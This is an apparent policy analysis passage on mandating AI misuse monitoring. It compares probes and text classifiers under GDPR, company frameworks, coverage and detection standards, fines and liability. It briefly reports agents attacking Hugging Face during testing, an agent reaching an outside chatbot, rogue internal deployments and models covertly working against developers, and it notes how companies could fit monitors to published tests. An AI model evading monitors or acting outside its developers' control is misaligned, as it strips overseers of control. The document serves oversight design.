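Congress has considered overriding state AI laws but hasn't done so. A bipartisan House draft from June would suspend them for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A Senate draft from September would also override them, impose a duty of care on AI companies, and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Democrats won both chambers in the November elections. Smith expects the differing state laws to remain in place afterward but thinks a federal standard could follow (*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, 2026). For now, SB 53 applies, and developers have to prepare for the RAISE Act.

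### Data protection

Privacy law restricts how companies can monitor. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), "processing" includes any operation on personal data, even deleting it. Conversations with a language model often contain personal data, so computing a probe score counts as processing even if the company immediately discards the activations. The company needs a legal basis, such as a legitimate interest in preventing misuse that outweighs the user's interests, and it must tell users about the processing. The GDPR gives stronger protection to information about health, religion or political opinions.

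Discarding the activations does make it easier to comply with two other GDPR principles, which limit what data a company collects and how long it keeps them. Stored activations would hardly be more private than stored text. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou et al., 2025) showed that the exact input can be recovered from them.

But a text classifier can also discard what it reads, so this advantage isn't specific to probes. The larger legal difference is between monitoring during the response and reviewing it later, since later review usually requires the company to keep the conversation. A company that samples 5% of its traffic at the moment of use could delete the other 95%, but it then couldn't search an account's history after finding something suspicious.

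A score stored with a user's account remains personal data, and a false one could do real damage. When harmful use is rare, nearly all of a probe's flags are false. Closing accounts automatically based on these scores could also violate the GDPR's limits on automated decisions that seriously affect people. Having a person review each case before the account is closed reduces both problems, but the company would need to keep some text for the reviewer to read.

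The EU's safety rules create a similar conflict. Signatories of the code must keep documentation of serious incidents for at least five years, and their reports must analyse the inputs and outputs that led to the incident. A company that has kept only a monitoring score can't supply that analysis. But deleting conversations for privacy reasons isn't automatically a breach, because the code asks for information only to the best of a company's knowledge and lets companies omit what other EU laws prevent them from sharing.

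Fines under the GDPR can reach 4% of worldwide turnover or €20 million, whichever is higher. That is more than the AI Act allows for failures under Article 55, so a cautious legal department may worry more about keeping too many conversations than about inadequate monitoring. California's privacy law also limits retention to what is reasonably necessary for the purpose the company disclosed.

Anthropic has also treated data retention as a safety question. In April 2026, it announced that it had finished an internal report on "how our Safeguards could be improved by updating our data retention policies" (Anthropic, 2026).

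### What the companies have promised

| Policy | What it promises on monitoring | Does it name internal monitoring? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.0 | "Classifier guards at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers" | No |
| Anthropic's safeguards report of May 2025 | Real-time classifiers and offline monitoring | No, but it allows for "non-LLM classifiers" |
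| Google's Frontier Safety Framework, September 2025 | "Monitoring and account moderation" among the possible safeguards | No |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | "Usage monitoring" as one way to guard against misuse | No |

Anthropic's promise, in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), is the most specific. For models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic promises a system that resists attacks at least as well as its first one did. Anthropic can choose the method, so it could keep its probe or replace it with another text classifier, as long as the whole system meets that standard. Sampled checks would not be enough, because they don't guard every response.

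According to the May 2025 report, Anthropic mainly wanted these classifiers to stop attackers who need dozens of answers over weeks or months. In addition to the real-time classifiers, Anthropic promised offline monitoring, which is useful against such attackers even if it covers only a sample. The report describes the classifiers as language models that read inputs and outputs, but Anthropic reserves the right to add other types, so it could add a linear probe without changing its plan.

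Anthropic has an "eyes on everything" goal for its internal work. It plans to log all critical AI development and have AI search the logs for security threats and misbehaviour by people or models. This would cover much of the activity where OpenAI's monitoring had a gap in July, but the goal concerns logs of what people and models did and doesn't mention activations. Anthropic ties the goal to models that could greatly speed up AI research.

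Google's framework is less prescriptive. It lists monitoring among the measures to use against misuse as appropriate, along with others such as safety training and user verification. For models that might work against their developers, it proposes automated monitoring of the models' written reasoning as a first safeguard. Google acknowledges that it may need other safeguards once a model can reason effectively in ways the monitor can't follow. Probes would be an obvious candidate, but Google doesn't commit to using them.

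OpenAI's framework lets the company argue that its safeguards are sufficient on several grounds, including usage monitoring, the model's reliable resistance to jailbreaks, and limiting access to trusted users. Models with "Critical" abilities, such as GPT-6 Astra in cybersecurity, need safeguards during development as well as after release. The framework doesn't require those safeguards to include a probe, even though OpenAI now uses probes as the first layer of its internal monitoring.

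#### Which promises can change

The companies can change all of these policies if they choose. Anthropic calls its policy a "voluntary framework" and had issued eight versions by May 2026, four of them in about three months. In version 3.0, it dropped an earlier commitment to reduce the risks from its own models to acceptable levels regardless of what its competitors did. It kept the classifier promise, with the warning that "Specifics may change", and none of the changes it listed for the next three versions affects that promise. Anthropic describes the goals in its separate safety roadmap as "not hard commitments". OpenAI has reserved the right to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards.

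California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks. They can change a framework, but if the change is material, they must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. Anthropic states that it addresses the specific requirements of laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance frameworks, so a promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy is enforceable under SB 53's requirement to follow published frameworks only if the compliance framework also contains it.

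In the EU, a signatory to the code that updates its framework must explain the changes and send the new version to the AI Office within five business days. It can't weaken its safeguards below what is appropriate under the code, whatever its own policy allows. If Anthropic dropped its probe and ran the second-stage classifier on all traffic instead, it would probably still comply with the code and with its own policy, at about 18 times the monitoring cost. If it dropped both and monitored only a small sample of traffic, it would break its current promise on classifiers and would have to convince the AI Office that its remaining safeguards were enough.

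## Which new requirements would change the decision?

A duty to monitor all traffic would favour probes, because they are the cheapest way for a large service to cover everything. A minimum detection rate could favour text monitors that cost much more. Under either duty, a company that runs a monitor avoids penalties, which adds a new benefit to the left side of the adoption inequality. Other requirements change terms already in the inequality.

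| Requirement | What it changes in the inequality | Effect on the case for a monitor | Who feels it most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor all traffic | Adds a penalty for gaps in coverage | Stronger, especially for cheap probes | Large services that now check samples |
| Minimum detection rate | Adds a penalty for weak monitors, but may raise the added cost | Stronger, mainly for more accurate monitors | Services facing harms that are hard to recognise |
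| Short reporting deadlines | Raise the cost of finding incidents or of missing them | Weaker if the clock starts at discovery, stronger if it starts at the incident | Companies that run agents |
| Liability for harm a reasonable monitor would have caught | Raises the share of harm the company bears (s) | Stronger | Companies with enough money to pay damages |
| Safe harbour for companies that run a monitor | Lowers s once the monitor is running | Stronger for adopting one, weaker for improving it | Companies that expect lawsuits |
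| Duties on hosts of open-weight models | Add a penalty and reduce the business lost through refusals | Stronger | Hosts with many competitors |

### Who has proposed rules on monitoring

OpenAI has made the most direct proposal. In September 2026 it asked Congress to require monitoring for misalignment, clear incident reports and prompt written notice when a model gets around security controls, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*. The request doesn't specify a monitoring technique, so a company could comply by reading text.

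Other proposals focus on outside testing. Quartz reports that Anthropic called in June for mandatory independent safety tests of the most powerful models. A draft federal bill would require large developers to publish a risk framework and obtain a form of third-party audit, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Such rules would create auditors who could check a company's internal monitor, but a company without a monitor might still pass.

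### A duty to cover everything

A 5% sample would not satisfy a full-coverage duty. The table gives the yearly cost of the remaining options in millions of dollars, using Goodfire's prices and the earlier assumption of $5 million a year for engineering. These costs exclude second checks, human review and refusals.

| Arrangement | 1 million exchanges a day | 1 billion exchanges a day |
|---|---|---|
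| Cheap text monitor on a 5% sample (no longer enough) | 0.1 | 99 |
| Cheap text monitor on everything | 2.0 | 1,978 |
| Probe built in-house, on everything | 5.1 | 73 |

For the larger service, the probe costs about 1/27 as much as the text monitor and less than the sample it would replace. The smaller service would do better with the text monitor or with bought probes, which would cost about $0.3 million.

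A company could satisfy this duty with a monitor that never fires, such as a probe that covers all traffic but has a threshold so high that it catches nothing. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* recommends using probes as the first stage of a cascade, but a duty that only requires coverage wouldn't require a second stage.

Lawmakers would also have to define "all traffic". Kwon and Casper (*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, 2026) point out that existing rules focus on systems offered to outside users, and that systems used inside a company could escape oversight because the rules' scope is ambiguous. A duty to monitor only customers' requests would not have covered the test in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

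### A minimum detection rate

A detection standard needs both a minimum detection rate and a maximum false-positive rate. Suppose a regulator required monitors to catch at least 75% of every kind of cyberattack while flagging at most 1% of ordinary prompts. In Google's tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash would have met that standard, but the probe would have failed. The probe caught only 73.7% of attacks spread over several turns and 57.5% of those hidden in stories, and it flagged 1.2% of long ordinary prompts.

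A company in this position would need a language model in its system, but it could keep the probe as a first stage with a lower threshold. Flash caught 79.3% of the attacks hidden in stories. For the pair to catch 75%, the probe would have to pass on about 95% of the attacks that Flash catches. If that meant sending 30% of all traffic to a cheap text monitor, the cascade would cost about $1,800 per million exchanges, a third as much as running the text monitor on everything.

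The result also depends on which harmless prompts the regulator counts. If the standard limited false alarms on harmless security questions to 10%, the probe would meet that limit at 6.7% and Flash would exceed it at 14.1%. None of the four monitors Google compared would then meet the whole standard.

A required detection rate should come with a limit on false alarms, because otherwise a company could meet it by refusing more requests. Anthropic describes this trade-off in the cybersecurity classifiers for Claude Fable 5. It widened the "safety margin", its term for the zone where it blocks many harmless requests so that fewer dangerous ones get through.

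Counting every missed attack equally would be crude, so a regulator could use a severity scale to give the worst ones more weight. Anthropic has drafted a scale for jailbreaks with five levels, each several times more serious than the one below. The score depends on how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack and how easy it is to find. Anthropic wants developers and governments to share such a scale.

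If the test is small, companies would sometimes fail it through bad luck. A monitor that catches 92% of attacks on average would fail a 90% standard about 18% of the time in a test with 100 attacks, but only about 1% of the time with 1,000.

### Claims that outsiders can check

Apollo Research, which tests whether models covertly work against their developers, has proposed a monitoring standard that outsiders could check. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) sets out six claims for evaluators to test from inside a company. The first is that monitors run in every internal deployment. The second is that they would detect a "rogue internal deployment", in which a model runs inside the company but outside its developers' control. The third is that the monitors themselves are trusted, which matters because developers often build them from their own models.

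The evaluators try to verify or disprove each claim, a method that Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends for safety claims generally. The method suits coverage well because an evaluator can disprove a claim of complete coverage by finding one unmonitored deployment. The ExploitGym runs at OpenAI in July would have disproved such a claim.

Detection is harder to verify, because real attacks by a model are rare. GovAI recommends that companies report the share of outputs they monitor, the share of simulated attacks that reach human review, the share of those that reviewers escalate, and the time between attack and detection. The three shares multiply. If a company monitors 90% of outputs, sends 80% of simulated attacks there to human review and escalates 90% of those, it acts on

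0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 65%

of attacks, provided that real attacks resemble the simulated ones and are equally common in unmonitored work. A company that published only the 90% would look much safer than it was.

Apollo's proposal covers detection during internal use, not customer traffic, and leaves out sandboxes and blocking. A regulator could adapt it to cover products and interfaces instead of internal deployments, and defined kinds of misuse instead of rogue deployments. Probes would count as coverage under such a standard, but would still have to pass the detection tests.

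Evaluators have begun to do this work. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a three-week exercise meant partly to estimate how much of its agent activity OpenAI monitored. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announces that a team of six will spend four months at OpenAI. That is two person-years of work, or $1 million at the $500,000 per person-year assumed earlier. Anthropic reports in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it has started giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's.

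The usefulness of such a check depends on the assessors' access and independence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes OpenAI's choice of assessors but argues that they have less than the employee-level access its chief executive had promised. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to staff unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently, although it can disclose that OpenAI declined to attest. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, go further and call for continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and access to whatever evaluators request unless the company gives a specific reason to refuse.

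The open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (AI Evaluator Forum, 2026) says that evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the company or accept pay that depends on their findings. This would probably prevent a firm that sells monitors to a developer from evaluating that developer's monitoring.

### How large a penalty?

Suppose a company earns $1 billion a year and spends $500 million on serving its model. A monitor would cost 1% of the serving cost, or $5 million a year. The company expects it to bring $1 million in avoided losses, so without a legal duty it would save $4 million by doing nothing. A fine changes the decision if

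chance of being caught × fine > $4 million

| Yearly chance of being caught | Fine needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | $4 million |
| 50% | $8 million |
| 10% | $40 million |
| 1% | $400 million |

Even if every offender were caught, a new duty with California's current maximum penalty of $1 million would change the decision only if the state could charge at least four violations. With the EU's maximum penalty of 3% of turnover, which is $30 million here, the chance of being caught would have to exceed about 13%. If regulators usually imposed a tenth of that maximum, even certain detection would not be enough.

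A fine tied to turnover deters large and small companies equally if they spend the same share of turnover on serving. A fixed $1 million fine would deter only companies that spend less than $125 million a year on serving, even if detection were certain.

Inspections can reduce the fine needed to make companies install a monitor. Charnock and colleagues note that Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to hire a third party each year to audit their compliance. If such an audit caught 80% of the companies that lacked a required monitor, a fine of just over $5 million would suffice. Auditors' mistakes weaken the incentive, because it depends on how much a monitor reduces the chance of a fine. If companies without a monitor had a 10% chance of being fined, the fine would need to be $50 million if compliant companies had a 2% chance of being fined, instead of $40 million if they had none.

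### When the reporting clock starts

Reporting deadlines can discourage monitoring. Suppose a company has a 10% chance of a serious incident each year, and an incident that becomes public costs it $5 million. The company would notice, and have to report, 20% of incidents without a monitor and 90% with one, and half of the incidents it misses become public anyway. If the monitor only detects incidents without preventing them, it raises the chance that an incident becomes public from 60% to 95%, which costs the company an average of $175,000 a year. Shortening a deadline that starts at discovery doesn't change this.

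Now suppose the reporting deadline runs from when the incident happens, and late reports carry a $50 million penalty. The monitor would save the company $1.75 million a year in expected penalties, ten times the cost of the extra publicity. A 72-hour deadline counted from the Hugging Face break-in would have expired by 15 July, five days before OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in.

A company can meet a deadline measured in hours if its monitor works. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) links to an OpenAI report on an agent that reached an outside chatbot. The monitor flagged the agent within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the case three minutes later. But a deadline counted from the incident would also punish a careful company whose good monitor missed something, so lawmakers might allow more time for companies that can show adequate coverage.

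The definition of an incident matters as much as the deadline. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that the entire EU reporting duty depends on what counts as a "serious incident". OpenAI's proposed trigger, a model getting around security controls, would cover a breach before anyone had established what damage it caused.

### Liability and safe harbours

Liability makes a company bear more of the harm it causes. In the earlier example, the smaller service could prevent an average of $8 million of harm a year with a cascade costing $5.7 million, but it bore only 30% of the harm. Suppose victims could sue for the other 70% whenever a reasonable monitor would have caught the incident. They would have to win at least 59% of the time to make the cascade worthwhile for the service.

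To win a liability suit, a plaintiff would need evidence. An expert could run a standard monitor on the conversation that led to the harm, but only if the company had kept a record of it. A company could also go bankrupt before paying. One with $20 million in assets can't lose more than that, so its avoidable loss would be at most 10% × 80% × $20 million, or $1.6 million a year. Liability therefore works best on large companies, which already have the strongest financial reasons to use probes.

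A safe harbour would protect a company from lawsuits over harm that its monitor missed. For the smaller service, which bears 30% of the harm, this protection would be worth at most $0.6 million a year, too little to justify the cascade.

The protection would be worth much more if companies otherwise had to pay for all harm, but they would then buy the cheapest monitor that qualified. If incidents would otherwise cost a company $10 million, a monitor that stops 80% of them would save it $8 million through prevention and $2 million through protection from liability for the rest. A monitor that stops 20% would also save it $10 million, with $2 million from prevention and $8 million from protection. A safe harbour therefore needs a tested detection rate as its entry condition, and regulators would have to raise that rate as monitors improved.

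### Duties on hosts

Ansari (2026) argues in *Beyond Training* that rules based on training computation leave a gap once a model is in use, and examines 20 ways to monitor, verify or control running models. Fifteen already have a commercial technical basis, although Ansari warns that this readiness depends on a cooperative host and users of low to medium ability.

A duty on every host would weaken the main commercial argument against monitoring, which is that customers can move to a host that refuses less. It would also make each monitor more effective. In the earlier example, a host that caught 90% of abusers stopped only 9% of abuse, because nine in ten of those caught continued elsewhere. If only three in ten could do so, monitoring would stop

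0.9 × (1 − 0.3) = 63%

of the abuse. The remaining abusers would use foreign hosts or their own hardware, which a national law can't easily reach.

Fine-tuning complicates a duty to use probes. Ansari notes that fine-tuning can remove safeguards inside a model while leaving platform-run controls in place. A host's probe falls between the two, because the host runs it but a customer's fine-tuning can change the activations it reads. The host may then have to refit the probe for each customized model. A duty that also allowed text monitors would let hosts avoid this refitting.

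### Objections to a mandate

A law that requires probes could commit companies to a technique that stops working. The UK AI Security Institute warns in its *Technical primer* (2026) that researchers still understand little about how well many monitoring techniques work. It also finds that several properties that make systems possible to monitor are weakening. Coverage and detection standards avoid this problem by letting companies choose the method. They can still become outdated, since a test made from this year's jailbreaks will be a poor guide to next year's attacks. O'Keefe and Winter argue in *Suspicious Minds* (2026) that progress in AI must not come at the expense of "scrutability". That principle could support rules on how developers design models, because a duty to monitor helps little if a model has no signals that monitors can detect.

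Small providers have a stronger complaint. If a service earns 6.7 cents per exchange, an engineering team costing $5 million a year would take 20% of its revenue at a million exchanges a day, but only 0.02% at a billion. The Next Web similarly argues that OpenAI's proposals describe what large laboratories already do and would force smaller ones to build new departments.

The usual reply is to exempt small companies. Anthropic's June proposal would apply only to developers that pass a computation threshold and also have either more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in research spending. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) likewise recommends that rules for the most advanced AI target large developers instead of particular models or uses. But an exemption based on developers' size would leave many hosts uncovered, and sharing the fixed cost would keep more of them covered.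 *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) studies probes that can be moved between models, using 300 reference examples and six open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. If such probes also work on larger models, a supplier could spread the cost of developing one probe over many hosts.

Companies may also train their monitors to pass the test. A good score doesn't prove that a monitor works, since *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* found that text classifiers, like the activation-based detector described earlier, often didn't use the rule they were meant to enforce. Evaluators can respond by keeping some cases secret, replacing them regularly and including pairs that differ only in whether the rule permits the action. A monitor that catches 98% of published attacks but 70% of secret ones has probably been fitted to the published cases.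 These measures make cheating harder, but they won't reveal attacks the evaluators haven't thought of.

Monitoring everyone is intrusive even when nearly everyone is innocent. Ansari points out that checking individual queries affects users' privacy in a way that oversight of training doesn't. A company can reduce the intrusion by not keeping the text of unflagged exchanges. At the rates used earlier, a second model would read 55,000 of every million exchanges and people would read 100. Outsiders could measure detection with simulated attacks, without reading customers' conversations. A company could still add probes for other purposes, such as detecting political opinions, so a mandate would need to list the permitted purposes and forbid others.

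Finally, a business that builds on a closed model can't run its own probe. The law could require that business to read text or keep records, but only whoever serves the model can be required to monitor its internals. The provider could return a probe score with each response, but that would help attackers reword their requests until one passed. The provider could more safely publish coverage and detection rates that an outside evaluator has checked, so that customers can compare providers.
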